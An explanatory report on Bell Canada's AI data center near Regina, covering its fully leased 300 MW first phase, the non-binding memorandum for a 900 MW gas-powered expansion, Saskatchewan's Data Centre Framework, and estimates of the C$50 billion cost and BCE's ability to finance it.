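# The $50 billion plan for a 1.2-gigawatt AI data center in Saskatchewan

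## What is Bell building outside Regina?

Bell Canada, the country's largest communications company, is building a data center for artificial intelligence on farmland just outside Regina, the capital of Saskatchewan. The part under construction will draw 300 megawatts (MW) of electricity. Two American companies have leased all of it, and Bell expects to open the first of four computer halls in the first half of 2027. On September 14, 2026, Bell and the provincial government announced a plan to add up to 900 MW. That would bring the project to 1.2 gigawatts (GW), and the total investment could exceed C$50 billion, according to *Bell AI Fabric to expand nation-building project in Saskatchewan* (2026), a release from Bell's parent company, BCE.

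The 300 MW first phase has tenants, a development agreement with the local municipality and steel frames already standing. For the 900 MW expansion, Bell and the province have only a non-binding memorandum of understanding. Bell tells Regina residents on its website that the expansion is not a done deal. The company says it will start building the expansion only when it has every approval and a commercial agreement with a tenant.

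### Why the size is a number of megawatts

A data center is one or more buildings full of computers that people use remotely. In one meant for AI, the computers sit in tall racks inside large rooms called data halls, which an operator can bring into service one at a time. The computers carry specialized chips, most commonly graphics processing units (GPUs), which chipmakers first designed to draw images for video games but which also suit the arithmetic inside AI models. Fast cabling connects the racks so that thousands of chips can work on the same job. That job is either training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, or inference, in which a finished model responds to requests from people and programs.

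Heavy equipment surrounds the halls. Transformers lower the high-voltage supply to a voltage computers can use, and backup equipment provides power during outages. Much of the rest is for cooling, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Bell will pump fluid through a sealed loop that carries heat from the hot equipment to units that release it outdoors.

Data center operators track power usage effectiveness, which is the electricity entering the site divided by the electricity reaching the computers. A perfect score would be 1.0, and Bell is aiming for 1.3. At that ratio, if the campus draws 300 MW in all, about 230 MW would go to computing and about 70 MW to cooling, conversion losses and lights.

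Developers plan, lease and announce data centers in megawatts because the electrical supply limits how many chips can run at once, whichever chips they are, and is much harder to change than the machines. Floor area and server counts soon become poor measures of a data center, because tenants replace their machines every few years and each new generation of chips packs more computing into the same space.

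A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and measures the rate of electricity use. An electric kettle takes about 1,500 watts, so the first phase, at its full 300 MW, would draw as much power as 200,000 kettles running at once. The full 1.2 GW would equal 800,000 kettles, in a province of roughly 1.25 million people. Data centers run day and night. Over a year, a constant 300 MW adds up to about 2.6 million megawatt-hours, and a constant 1.2 GW to about 10.5 million. Real consumption would be somewhat lower, since tenants seldom run every machine at full power.

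The first phase would equal about 7.7 percent of Saskatchewan's record load of 3,910 MW, set in 2021, according to CBC figures in Wealth Professional's *Bell to invest $1.7 billion in Saskatchewan AI data centre build*. The Logic, a Canadian business newsroom, puts the share higher, at about a tenth of current demand on the grid of SaskPower, the province-owned electric utility. The two shares differ mostly because the first is based on record demand and the second on current demand. The full 1.2 GW would equal nearly a third of the record, although Bell plans to run the expansion off the grid, on its own gas-fired generation.

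The campus would be a small share of the world's data center capacity. The real estate broker JLL expects global capacity to double to 200 GW by the end of the decade, The Logic reported. The first phase would be less than 0.2% of that total, and the full 1.2 GW would be about 0.6%.

### How a telephone company came to this

BCE Inc., which is listed in Toronto and New York, owns Bell, and Mirko Bibic is chief executive of both. The group sells mobile phone service, internet access and television. In *Bell goes even bigger on AI with a huge Saskatchewan data centre*, Hemmadi (2026) reported for The Logic that growth in that business has slowed in Canada and that Bell has bet heavily on selling AI services to companies and governments.

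Bell launched Bell AI Fabric, its arm for building and leasing AI data centers, in May 2025 with a plan for six hydro-powered sites in British Columbia totaling more than 500 MW. Data Center Frontier's *CoreWeave and Bell Canada Reset AI Data Center Scale* lists two early sites of 7 MW each, in Kamloops and Merritt, and a third of 26 MW, also in Kamloops. The first phase in Saskatchewan alone is more than 40 times the size of either 7 MW site.

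The Regina project accounted for 300 of the roughly 335 MW that Bell AI Fabric had under contract across the country by August 6, 2026, when BCE held its second-quarter call with analysts (BCE, 2026). In October 2025, Bell had expected to sell 73 MW through 2028, and the Regina project raised that to 373 MW. A site in Winnipeg and a second stage at Merritt were also under way.

On the same call, Bibic spoke of a "line of sight" to 800 MW in total, a figure BCE had used since March. Less than six weeks later, Bell announced an expansion in Saskatchewan that would exceed 800 MW by itself.

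### A quarter section in Sherwood

The site lies in the Rural Municipality of Sherwood, which surrounds Regina. Rural municipalities govern most of the farmland in southern Saskatchewan, and each has an elected council led by a reeve, roughly a mayor. Sherwood is separate from the city, and its council of seven, not Regina's city council, decides what Bell may do with the land. BCE's *Transformational Announcement for Bell AI Fabric* (2026), a set of slides for investors, loosely describes Sherwood as "part of the capital city of Regina".

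Bell owns the land. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Vice-President's response*, a document on the project, describes the site as 65 hectares (about 160 acres) of agricultural land. Baxtel's data center directory entry, *Bell*, places it on Old 16 Road, just south of the city. The University of Regina and Saskatchewan Polytechnic are about a six-minute drive away.

Bell chose this field mainly for its power and fiber connections. A SaskPower substation is next door, and four separate fiber-optic routes connect the site to Bell's national network, partly over lines belonging to SaskTel, the provincially owned telephone company. The site also had room to grow. In March, six months before the expansion became public, BCE was already describing two adjacent parcels of farmland to investors as space for future data centers.

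The first phase consists of four buildings, each about 10 meters high. Bell is piling the stripped topsoil into banks 4 meters tall to screen the buildings and muffle the noise.

The buildings' floor area is less clear. The Government of Saskatchewan's *Saskatchewan Welcomes Historic Investment, New Jobs and Partnerships* (2026) describes a development of 90,000 square feet, or about two acres. At that size, 300 MW would come to more than 3,000 watts per square foot, about the power of two electric kettles, so the figure more likely covers a single building or only the floor under the racks.

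### Landlord and tenants

Bell's role resembles a landlord's. It provides the real estate, cooling and network connection. It also arranges the electricity and passes that cost on to the tenants, who supply and pay for their own computers.

Bell is spending about $1.7 billion on the first phase, while the tenants' hardware is worth roughly $10 billion. Policy Options, a Canadian public policy magazine, attributes the $10 billion figure to Bibic.

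The plan appeals to Bell because AI chips lose their value faster than buildings do. If a better chip comes out in 2028, Bell's tenants will be responsible for replacing the old ones. Bell also builds only when it has signed contracts. Hemmadi quotes Bibic describing the approach as "Build when we have a contract, not 'build and they will come.'"

That leaves Bell depending on two companies, Cerebras and CoreWeave. Both are what the industry calls neoclouds, young firms that rent out computing power for AI and do little else.

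**Cerebras**, of Sunnyvale, California, designs its own unusual chips. Chipmakers normally print many chips on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cut them apart. Cerebras leaves the wafer nearly whole and uses it as one giant processor. Data doesn't have to move between separate chips, which makes the machines especially fast at inference. The company sells its hardware and also runs a cloud service, and a large staff in Toronto writes much of its software. Early in 2026 it agreed to supply OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with 750 MW of inference capacity, several times what it is taking in Regina. Bell may resell some of the computing that Cerebras installs there to Canadian businesses and governments.

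**CoreWeave**, based in Livingston, New Jersey, buys GPUs from the leading supplier, Nvidia, assembles them into large clusters, and rents them to companies including Microsoft and OpenAI. It already had a Canadian data center in Cambridge, Ontario, whose main user is the Toronto AI company Cohere.

Cerebras is taking 160 MW and CoreWeave 140 MW, according to Hemmadi, whose news report is the only source for the split. BCE's March slides named both tenants and said all of the capacity was under contract, but neither the slides nor Bell's joint announcement with the province gave a figure for each tenant. The two figures do add up to the full 300 MW. They also fit the layout in Baxtel's directory, which assigns two halls to each tenant and would put about 80 MW in each Cerebras hall and 70 MW in each CoreWeave hall.

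In its slides, BCE describes its agreements with the tenants as long-term and non-cancellable, with monthly charges due in advance, but does not give the number of years. This description partly answers an objection in Policy Options that no publicly disclosed term requires the tenants to stay, and that they would take their hardware with them if they left. BCE received a first installment of just under $100 million from the tenants in the second quarter of 2026.

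A non-cancellable lease also depends on the tenant's ability to keep paying, and the AI business is volatile. CoreWeave's share price has swung with fears of an AI bubble. Groq, the chip company that was to anchor Bell's first AI data center, in effect sold itself to Nvidia in December 2025. BCE says that both Regina tenants are large companies with strong access to capital, and that a site with this much power would find new tenants if one of them left. The second claim is plausible while power is scarce, but it hasn't been tested.

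### From rezoning to steel

Sherwood's council rezoned the land before Bell formally announced the project. It gave the rezoning bylaw a first reading on January 19, 2026, and unanimously passed the remaining two readings on February 9, after a public hearing. Bibic and Saskatchewan Premier Scott Moe presented the project on March 16. Bell (2026) said it was the company's largest investment ever in the province and would be the largest purpose-built AI data center development in Canada.

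The reeve and three councillors resigned in March, which left too few members to hold a vote. On April 10, the province appointed an interim reeve and three councillors to serve until the November municipal election. Responding to rumors about the departures, Bell stresses that the four resigned and that nobody removed them for opposing the project. On April 20, the new council of three elected and four appointed members unanimously approved the development agreement between Bell and the municipality, the only item still outstanding.

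Site work began the next day. On May 4 Bell (2026) named its first contractors, most of them from Saskatchewan. Hipperson Construction of Regina took on the early works and the management of building construction, Maxie's Excavating of Saskatoon the earthworks, and Soletanche Bachy Canada the piling, the deep columns that carry a building's weight down to firm ground. Behlen Industries was to supply pre-engineered buildings. A factory makes their steel components to a standard design and crews assemble them on site, which is much faster than building from scratch. By mid-November Bird Construction, a national contractor, was leading a team of 32 firms from Saskatchewan and the surrounding prairie region.

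Construction has moved fast. When BCE reported to analysts on August 6, the piling was complete and the first structural steel was going up. On October 1, Bell and the province held an event at the site to mark its progress, with all four buildings taking shape, according to BCE's *Newsroom*. Quintet (2026), in *Bell’s Saskatchewan AI Data Centre Takes Shape Ahead of 2027 Opening*, reported that more than 500 people were then on site. Simes (2026), in *Construction of Bell Canada’s AI data centre in Saskatchewan scaling up*, reported that the provincial minister spoke in front of a frame of steel beams and that the opposition party called on the government to consult before building.

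Five weeks later, the number of workers appeared to have more than doubled. On November 5, Bibic told analysts that the project had brought more than 1,100 workers to the site, according to BNN Bloomberg's *BCE reports operating revenue totalled $6.18B in third quarter* (2026). Crews grow quickly once frames are up and the electricians and pipefitters can start. But Bibic's wording could also cover everyone who has worked there since April, so the two figures may not be comparable.

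### When it is due to open

Bell plans to open the first of the four halls in the first half of 2027 and the others at intervals of about three months, with all four running by the end of that year. Revenue should start in the second half of 2027.

Bell has used "first phase" to mean two different things. BCE's March slides labeled the four parts of the 300 MW site Phases 1 to 4. When Bibic told analysts in August that the "first phase" was on track for the first half of 2027, he meant the opening of the first hall, perhaps a quarter of the capacity. By October the company was using the term for all four buildings, but it has not promised all 300 MW by the middle of 2027.

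Before the first hall can open, the site needs a grid connection, and the tenants then have to install and test their machines. SaskPower expects to complete the first stage of the transmission connection by the end of 2026. In mid-November, Bell was still building the high-voltage substation on its side of the connection. Bell says the project also needs a provincial environmental impact assessment before operations begin.

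In November, Bell's target date for the first hall was the same as in March. On the August call, an analyst asked why spending on the project had slipped from the second and third quarters of the year into the third and fourth. Curtis Millen, BCE's chief financial officer, replied that construction was on time and only the payment dates had moved. He said Bell had ordered nearly all the equipment, with penalties for suppliers who deliver late. This is Bell's own account of its progress, but The Canadian Press did photograph the steel in late summer.

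Sherwood's council has approved zoning bylaws for the expansion, Blake (2026) reported on November 6 in *Bell’s Massive AI Data Centre Expansion Clears Key Vote Near Regina*. The vote settles how the land can be used but does not allow Bell to build or operate anything on it.

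## What did Bell and Saskatchewan agree to in September 2026?

Bell and the province announced the expansion on September 14, 2026, the opening day of the Canada Investment Summit in Toronto. The summit was the first of its kind in the country. Foreign investors, including some of the world's biggest asset managers, came to hear about projects in energy, critical minerals, defense and other sectors. Prime Minister Mark Carney presented the project alongside Moe and Bibic, and former prime ministers Jean Chrétien and Stephen Harper attended, according to The Canadian Press' *Bell AI data centre expansion in Sask. announced at investment summit* (2026). Moe compared the data center to the railroad that Canadians built across the continent 150 years ago.

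Only Bell and the province are parties to the memorandum behind the announcement. The federal government is not, despite Carney's place on the stage.

### The terms

Bell and the province each described the terms in a statement that day. The main term is the size of the expansion, "up to" 900 MW. That wording sets no minimum, so a much smaller expansion would still fit the memorandum.

Bell would build in phases, adding capacity as customers commit to it. BCE did not give the number, size or dates of the phases in its release. When Bell announced the first 300 MW in March, it already had tenants and a date for the first hall.

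The electricity for the added capacity would come from natural gas plants developed by partners, though Bell did not name a partner in September. The province described the same capacity as "provided by Bell" under its rule that new data centers bring their own power, which means Bell has to find the electricity even though others would build the plants. SaskPower would keep supplying the first 300 MW from the grid, and the expansion would not increase that allocation.

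Bell also agreed to put the head office of Bell AI Fabric in Saskatchewan. Bell AI Fabric is one business within the BCE group, which has its own head office in Montreal. The province expects the new office to be in the Regina area and to employ about 100 managers, according to paNOW's *Bell Canada announces major Sask. AI data centre project expansion* (2026). This is the term Bell could most easily carry out without a new tenant or power plant. Bell's wording is consistent with that, since it wrote that Bell AI Fabric "will" establish the office but that the extra capacity "would" come from gas. However, Bell also listed the office among the plans that might not work out.

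The remaining commitments are less specific. The new halls would use the same sealed cooling system as the first phase and take no municipal water. Bell also promised to work with Saskatchewan suppliers, Indigenous partners, and colleges and universities, but gave no amounts or targets.

### What a non-binding memorandum commits each side to

A memorandum of understanding is a written record of what two parties intend to do. Companies and governments often sign one early in a large project, when they agree on the outline but don't yet know enough to write a contract. Bell and Saskatchewan don't yet know how many megawatts customers will lease, or what a partner will charge to generate the power. "Non-binding" means that neither side can sue the other for not going ahead. Such documents often include a few binding clauses, such as one on confidentiality, but it is unclear whether this one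 does.

Bell therefore has no obligation to Saskatchewan to build data halls, create jobs or spend money, and it can shrink, delay or drop the expansion. The province isn't obliged to give Bell a permit, and it could hardly have promised one. Canadian courts generally don't let a government commit in advance to the outcome of a decision that a statute leaves to a minister or regulator, such as whether to approve a project after an environmental assessment.

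The memorandum is still useful to Bell. A tenant wants to know there will be power before it signs a lease, a power company wants a tenant before it orders turbines, which are expensive and slow to arrive, and lenders want to see both. Because the province publicly supports the plan, Bell can negotiate with all of them at once and tell each that the government wants the project. Bell and the province would also be embarrassed to abandon an expansion they announced beside a prime minister, although embarrassment is a much weaker deterrent than liability for breach of contract.

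The first day's news made it easy to miss how little was settled. Neither The Canadian Press nor paNOW mentioned the memorandum in the reports cited above. Prisciak (2026), in *Bell AI data centre project near Regina to quadruple in size*, reported for CTV News, which is part of BCE, that the project's size and scope "have quadrupled", attributing this to the province. Other reports were more careful. Blake (2026), in *Bell Plans $50 Billion AI Expansion in Saskatchewan*, called the expansion "a proposal for now", and Friesen (2026) mentioned the memorandum in the headline, *Bell's Saskatchewan AI expansion rests on a memorandum*.

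### Bell's conditions and the minister's answer

Bell made the expansion depend on several things that it did not have in September.

Bell named no tenant for the 900 MW. Filling it would take between five and six more leases the size of Cerebras' 160 MW.

Commercial agreements come next. These would include the leases and, presumably, contracts with whoever builds the gas plants. Bell said the agreements must be on "acceptable terms", which leaves it free to reject a customer or a power price it doesn't like.

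Bell also needs to get permits and approvals in time. Sherwood's council has since approved zoning bylaws for the expansion, separately from its February rezoning for the first phase. Bell said development would be subject to "any relevant environmental assessments", but did not say which ones it expected to apply to the halls or the plants.

After listing these risks, BCE told investors that "there can be no assurance that the expansion will occur". Listed companies attach such warnings to almost every forecast because Canadian and American securities laws give them some protection from lawsuits over failed forecasts if they disclose the risks. The warning alone is therefore weak evidence that Bell doubts the plan. The missing customers and power plants are better evidence of how much remains to be done.

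Jeremy Harrison sounded much surer. He is the minister responsible for Crown Investments Corporation, the holding company for Saskatchewan's Crown corporations. Two days after the summit, the radio host Evan Bray asked him whether the expansion was a done deal and whether he had signed a memorandum. "This project is going forward," Harrison replied, according to the transcript in CKOM's *Power, jobs and costs* (2026). He went on to talk about the government's discussions with Bell, the prime ministers at the announcement and the importance of controlling data, but did not mention the memorandum in that answer.

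Bell tells Regina residents that the expansion is not final. Harrison's reply is accurate if "this project" means the whole data center, since the first phase is going forward. Harrison may also have been stating what the government intends. But Bray had asked about the expansion, and on that question Bell's account deserves more weight, because Bell would have to sign the leases and answers to securities regulators for what it tells investors.

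### The Data Centre Framework

The province says it has approved the expansion under the Data Centre Framework, a policy Harrison had presented at Bell's construction site on August 27, 18 days before the summit.

More than 30 applications for data centers were then pending. Saskatchewan had little experience with the sector. SaskTel ran six data centers for cloud storage, and Bell's was the first major outside investment, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Saskatchewan says new data centres must be Canadian owned* (2026). The province also had no single set of rules for such projects, so developers had to work through separate general rules on electricity, the environment and land use, according to the law firm Blakes' commentary on the framework.

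The framework consists of six principles:

1. Canadian ownership. News reports described this as a requirement, but Blakes noted that the province's term is "preferred partners". It is unclear whether a foreign company could still qualify, how much of a company Canadians must own, and whether the principle covers tenants as well as landlords. The last point matters for Bell, whose two tenants are American.
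2. Data sovereignty. A new center should add to Canada's capacity to store data and run computing at home.
3. Saskatchewan jobs and partnerships. The province set no minimum. Harrison said that Bell's first phase, which he credited with three to five jobs per megawatt once spin-offs are counted, would probably be the benchmark, CJME reported.
4. Operating experience. Developers should be reliable and stable, with a record in the industry. Again, there is no specific test.
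5. Bring Your Own Power. Developers must generate or arrange their own electricity at their own cost, so that they don't strain SaskPower's grid or use up capacity for exports to other provinces.
6. Centralized intake. Crown Investments Corporation and the Ministry of Trade and Export Development receive and assess all applications through one process.

Most of these are matters of judgment. Only the fifth is close to a rule that a developer could check for itself, and even for that one, the province has not yet explained how private generation will fit with SaskPower's legal position as the electricity supplier.

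The framework leaves existing approvals in place. Rural municipalities keep their control over land use, and any public consultation is up to them. Bill Huber, president of the association that represents them, agreed with that arrangement. Randy Goulden, his counterpart for towns and cities, welcomed the framework but said that municipalities "must have a seat at the table". The rules on environmental assessment did not change either, so developers still have to work out for themselves whether their project needs one.

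At about the same time, the federal government published its own principles for responsible data centers, which a broad group of companies endorsed. The federal principles overlap heavily with Saskatchewan's. Under them, data centers should bring lasting local benefits, avoid pushing electricity costs onto other customers, limit and report their use of fresh water, respect local approval processes and strengthen Canada's computing capacity. The principles don't create new approvals.

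Bell's first phase is exempt from the Saskatchewan framework because it draws on the grid. When reporters asked why the province had not published the policy before construction began, Harrison said the government had already been working with the guidelines in mind and had wanted to move quickly, CKOM reported. He added that it could move quickly because the province had electricity to offer Bell. But a proposed data center in Moose Jaw, west of Regina, stalled because it could not get enough electricity.

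### An approval in 18 days

paNOW reported on September 14 that the province had approved Bell's expansion under the framework. The approval means that the government has looked at the proposal and wants it to proceed. It does not replace a permit, a zoning decision or an environmental assessment.

The assessment was probably well under way before the framework came out, because eighteen days would be a very short time to assess a 900 MW project from scratch. Harrison spoke of a series of discussions with Bell, and Bell had been showing investors the neighboring parcels since March. It is unclear whether the expansion was one of the 30 or more applications already in line.

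The framework also suited Bell well, as a Canadian company that has run communications networks for more than a century and whose own first phase was the likely benchmark for jobs. When Bell announced the expansion, it described its commitments in nearly the same terms as the framework: Canadian control, data sovereignty, local jobs and investment, and power from outside the grid. It said these principles made investment on this scale possible. This close fit suggests that the government drafted its policy with Bell's next project in mind, though Saskatchewan might well have chosen similar principles without Bell. Ontario also gives priority to data sovereignty, and Alberta prefers data centers that supply their own power.

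Other applicants can probably learn more from the decision than from the six principles. The province approved Bell's project before Bell had named a tenant or a company to build the power plant, though it may not do the same for other developers.

### Is it the largest investment in Canada's history?

The expansion's promoters disagreed about what record it would set. The province called it the largest private-sector capital investment in Canada's history, according to paNOW. Carney and Bell said it would be the largest capital investment in Saskatchewan's history. Harrison, who put the cost at $52 billion, called it only "one of the largest" private investments in the province's history. Karadeglija (2026), in *Bell AI data centre expansion in Sask. announced at investment summit*, attributed Harrison's wording to the provincial government as a whole.

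The national claim is hard to defend. The title usually goes to LNG Canada, a plant on the British Columbia coast that liquefies natural gas for export, together with the pipeline that feeds it. Its owners approved it in 2018 at about $40 billion, and it began exporting in 2025. Prices in Canada have risen by roughly a quarter since 2018, so that sum is now worth about $50 billion, close to the figure for Bell's full project. LNG Canada's owners have built their plant, but only about $12 billion of the Saskatchewan total, including the tenants' computers, is for the phase now under construction.

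In December 2024, the Canadian investor Kevin O'Leary proposed Wonder Valley, a group of data centers near Grande Prairie in northwestern Alberta. Its projected investment of about $70 billion is larger than that of Bell's plan.

The claim about Saskatchewan is better supported. The province's largest private investment so far is BHP's Jansen potash mine, east of Saskatoon. BHP put its cost at about $14 billion in 2023, and it has risen since. Bell's full project would cost more than three times the 2023 figure. The first phase alone, at about $12 billion, would not exceed it, so the provincial record also depends on Bell building a good part of the expansion.

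### Is it Canada's largest data center?

In March, Bell Canada said it was building the country's largest purpose-built AI data center. In July, Meta, the American owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced a larger one, a $13 billion project in Sturgeon County, north of Edmonton, with its own $4.6 billion gas-fired power plant. Meta's data center is planned at 1 GW and can grow to 1.8 GW.

| Project | Planned size | Stage |
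|---|---|---|
| Bell, first phase, near Regina | 300 MW | Under construction and fully leased |
| Bell, expansion, near Regina | Up to 900 MW | Province approves; memorandum is non-binding |
| Meta, Sturgeon County, Alberta | 1 GW, with room for 1.8 GW | Announced July 2026 |
| Wonder Valley, near Grande Prairie, Alberta | Up to 7.5 GW | Proposed December 2024 |

At 1.2 GW, Bell's site would be somewhat larger than Meta's initial 1 GW project. That comparison overstates Bell's relative size, because the 1.2 GW includes an optional expansion and the 1 GW does not. Bell's first phase is less than a third the size of Meta's initial project. If both companies built everything they have described, Bell's site would be about two-thirds the size of Meta's.

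Alberta accounts for more than 90 percent of the data center capacity that developers plan to build in Canada, according to the law firm Lawson Lundell. Much of that will probably never be built. Alberta's grid operator has allocated all of the 1,200 MW it set aside for data centers in the first stage of its program, which happens to equal the capacity of Bell's full project. Developers have asked for far more than the grid can reliably supply, according to another firm, BLG (2026). Like Saskatchewan, Alberta now encourages new developers to supply their own power.

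Other governments in Canada have taken different positions on large data centers. In May, the Government of Canada (2026) announced that it and Telus, one of Bell's main rivals, were "advancing work" on large-scale AI computing, though that wording does not commit either of them to building anything. In June, Manitoba's premier, Wab Kinew, said that a large data center southeast of Winnipeg would not go ahead, because of its size and the energy it needed.

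By late August, with Meta's project public, The Canadian Press was describing Bell's first phase more narrowly, as set to be the country's largest Canadian-owned facility. That claim is easier to defend, because Meta is American and Wonder Valley is still a proposal. In September, Carney called Bell's project the largest "sovereign" AI infrastructure in Canada. Ownership of the building is a matter of record, but whether computing that American tenants own and run there counts as sovereign is open to dispute.

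## What does the $50 billion consist of, and who would pay it?

About four-fifths of the $50 billion would probably go toward computers, which Bell would not buy or own. The total, which BCE announced in September, covers the data center, the tenants' computers and the power plants. Neither Bell nor the province has published a breakdown.

Bell gives "$50B+" as the cost of the full 1.2 GW campus, including nearly $12 billion for the first phase. The expansion alone would therefore cost about $40 billion, although news reports often give the full $50 billion as its cost.

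### Why $52 billion also appears

Harrison put the cost at $52 billion. CKOM used both "$52-billion" and "more than $50 billion" in presenting his September interview, without explaining the difference. The figures are consistent, since BCE said only that investment could exceed $50 billion. Harrison may have been using an estimate that Bell rounded down. The number may also be the sum of $12 billion for the first phase and $40 billion for the expansion, but neither Bell nor the province has confirmed this.

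Bell says that it and its partners will pay about $3 billion in provincial sales tax on the "initial build". At Saskatchewan's 6 percent rate, that is the tax on $50 billion, so "initial build" must mean the whole campus. The tax on a $12 billion first phase would be only about $700 million. Bell also seems to have applied the rate to the full $50 billion, including the power plants.

The first phase's $12 billion has caused confusion because it has been used for both a cost and a forecast of benefits. Wealth Professional used it for the combined cost of Bell's buildings and the tenants' hardware, and CTV News called it investment in the province. But in March, according to Cartt.ca's *Bell AI Fabric to build new 300 MW data centre in Saskatchewan*, Bell used the same number for the "economic value" that the site might generate for Saskatchewan over time through jobs, taxes and wider benefits.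 The cost is mostly for machines built abroad, and the two figures should not be added together or used interchangeably.

### The cost per megawatt

As a rough guide, Bell's $1.7 billion for the 300 MW first phase works out to about $5.7 million per megawatt. At that rate, the buildings and equipment for the full 1.2 GW would cost $6.8 billion, including $5.1 billion for the expansion. That would leave about $43 billion of the $50 billion for computers and power plants.

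The tenants' $10 billion of hardware costs about $33 million per megawatt. At that rate, hardware for the full campus would cost $40 billion. Only about $3 billion would then remain for the gas plants, or $5 billion if the total is $52 billion.

That is a plausible price for 900 MW of gas-fired power. Developers of recent American plants have quoted around US$2,000 to US$2,500 per kilowatt. At $1.40 to the US dollar, 900 MW would cost $2.5 billion to $3.2 billion. Meta's plant in Alberta looks more expensive, at $4.6 billion for a 1 GW data center, and at the same rate Bell's would cost about $4 billion. A plant that isn't connected to the grid also needs spare generators, since it has no outside supply when one breaks down. A range of $3 billion to $6 billion allows for that.

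| Part | First phase | Expansion (estimate) | Full 1.2 GW (estimate) | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment | $1.7 billion | $5.1 billion | $6.8 billion | Bell, with some prepayment by tenants |
| Computers | About $10 billion | $30 billion | $40 billion | Tenants |
| Gas plants | None | $3–6 billion | $3–6 billion | Bell and a partner |
| Total | Nearly $12 billion | $38–41 billion | $50–53 billion | |

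The estimate matches both published figures, which suggests that Bell calculated its total in much the same way, by scaling up the first phase and adding power plants. The match doesn't show that the expansion would cost that much.

The computers could cost more. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center cost US$50 billion to US$60 billion, with about US$35 billion going to Nvidia. At the same exchange rate, Nvidia's part alone would be nearly $59 billion for 1.2 GW. But Huang sells the chips and has reason to get customers used to high prices. His figure also may not fit this project, because more than half of the first phase will hold Cerebras machines. If he was counting only the power that reaches the computers, which would be about 230 MW of Bell's 300 MW, most of the gap disappears.

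Bell's own $5.7 million per megawatt looks low, since industry estimates for a data center without its computers usually start at about US$10 million ($14 million) per megawatt. Cheap farmland, factory-made steel buildings that are quick to put up, and a substation next door may explain part of the gap. The tenants may also be paying for some of the equipment inside the halls, which would put part of the building cost in their $10 billion. At the usual industry rate, the expansion's buildings would cost nearly $13 billion instead of $5 billion, and Bell would have to pay the difference or persuade its tenants to pay it.

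All of these figures are for one set of computers. Tenants that replaced them every five or six years would buy three or four sets over two decades.

### What the first phase should earn

BCE is paying for its part of the first phase with debt and cash on hand. It expected to spend about $1.3 billion of the $1.7 billion in 2026, most of it in the second half of the year. The tenants are to pay about $400 million in set-up fees and prepayments, including just under $100 million that BCE received in the second quarter. According to BCE, Millen told analysts in August that this money counts toward free cash flow, the cash a company has left after running its business and paying for new equipment. The tenants' payments are therefore adding a little to one of BCE's main financial measures before any hall has opened.

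Once all four halls are running, BCE expects them to bring in about $500 million a year. About $400 million of that would be EBITDA, a rough measure of operating profit before interest, taxes and equipment depreciation. Free cash flow would be more than $250 million a year. BCE gave these projections on its March 16 call with investors, according to Quartr's summary, *BCE (BCE) Status update summary* (2026).

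The difference between revenue and EBITDA is only $100 million, which has to cover all the running costs, so it can't include much of the electricity. The site could use 2.6 million megawatt-hours in a year, and $100 million spread over that amount is less than four cents per kilowatt-hour, well below what a large industrial customer pays in Saskatchewan. The projections therefore support BCE's statement that it passes the cost of power through to its tenants.

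BCE puts the first phase's return at about 20 percent a year. That figure depends heavily on how long the tenants keep paying, and BCE has said only that the initial terms are long and that the tenants can renew. If Bell spends $1.7 billion and then receives $400 million a year, the return is about 6 percent if the payments last five years, just under 20 percent if they last ten, and about 22 percent if they last fifteen. This calculation ignores taxes, the prepayments, the construction period and whatever the buildings are worth at the end. BCE's figure is therefore reasonable if the leases run for about ten years, or if Bell can quickly find new tenants at a similar rent.

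### How much more BCE can afford

The building work already shows in BCE's accounts. In the third quarter of 2026, capital spending was 49 percent higher than a year earlier and free cash flow was 16 percent lower, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *BCE Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026). The Regina project was only one cause, because BCE is also laying fiber in the United States through Ziply Fiber, an internet provider it bought in 2025.

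BCE's revenue rose 2.2 percent to $6.18 billion, and profit for common shareholders was $630 million, BNN Bloomberg reported. Profit was much higher a year earlier, mainly because BCE had booked a gain of about $5.2 billion from selling its stake in Maple Leaf Sports & Entertainment. Sales of AI services to businesses grew 41 percent but are still a small part of the total.

BCE kept its annual dividend at $1.75 a share, which costs about $1.6 billion a year. It had cut the dividend by more than half in May 2025, from $3.99, to free up cash. Another cut would be unpopular with BCE's shareholders, many of whom bought the stock for its dividend.

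BCE also has a lot of debt. At the end of June, its net debt was roughly $40 billion, or about 3.7 times its annual EBITDA, and it expected interest expense of nearly $1.9 billion for the year. It has promised to bring the ratio down to 3.5 by the end of 2027. It set out to raise $7 billion by selling businesses it doesn't consider central and had reached $6.6 billion by August. Lenders were still willing to finance it in June, when it sold $2.5 billion of new debt, and it had $4.6 billion in cash and available credit.

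Some of the money for data centers comes from BCE's phone and internet business. On the August call, Bibic said BCE had been cutting capital spending on Canadian telecommunications because of "unfavourable regulatory decisions" and redirecting the money to AI Fabric and American fiber. Customers may therefore be going without network upgrades that BCE would otherwise have made, though BCE might have cut that spending anyway.

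BCE has not published a financing plan for the expansion. The closest it has come was in August, when an analyst at the bank CIBC asked about its willingness to spend more. Bibic said BCE would fund its growth from 335 MW to 800 MW as it signed contracts. His answer predates the expansion plan, which would take the total past 1,200 MW.

Borrowing $5.1 billion for the new buildings all at once would raise BCE's debt from 3.7 to about 4.2 times its current EBITDA. If the buildings then earned as much per megawatt as the first phase, they would add $1.2 billion a year to EBITDA, and the ratio would fall to about 3.8. Bell can ease the strain in the years before that income arrives by building in phases and collecting money from tenants in advance. If tenants prepaid at the same rate as in the first phase, they would cover about $1.2 billion.

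Those sums leave out the power plants. Bell tells Regina residents that it would fund the plants together with an experienced operator, which would build and manage them. BCE's release described the generation as "partner-developed", which might suggest that Bell wouldn't have to pay for it. Bell has not disclosed how it and the operator would split the cost. Half of the cost would be another $1.5 billion to $3 billion.

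Bell says it has neither requested nor received subsidies from the province or any municipality. That statement does not cover SaskPower's spending on the grid. It also does not mention the federal government, though Bibic said in March of the first phase that there was "no public money allocated to this".

The expansion has no tenant and probably won't earn BCE much before 2029. Bibic told analysts that even a contract signed in late 2027 would bring in little revenue in 2028, because the halls take time to build.

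### Who bears which risk

The leases put most of the risks of the AI business on the tenants, whose rent does not depend on how busy the machines are or what the tenants can charge for computing. According to Quartr, Bell also has protection against inflation and some form of "credit protection". Landlords often get credit protection through a deposit, a bank's promise to pay if the tenant doesn't, or a guarantee from a parent company. BCE has not said publicly which kind it has or how many months of rent it would cover.

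Bell still bears most of the construction risk. Early orders and factory-made buildings limit that risk, but BCE has not described any contract term that would make tenants pay for cost overruns.

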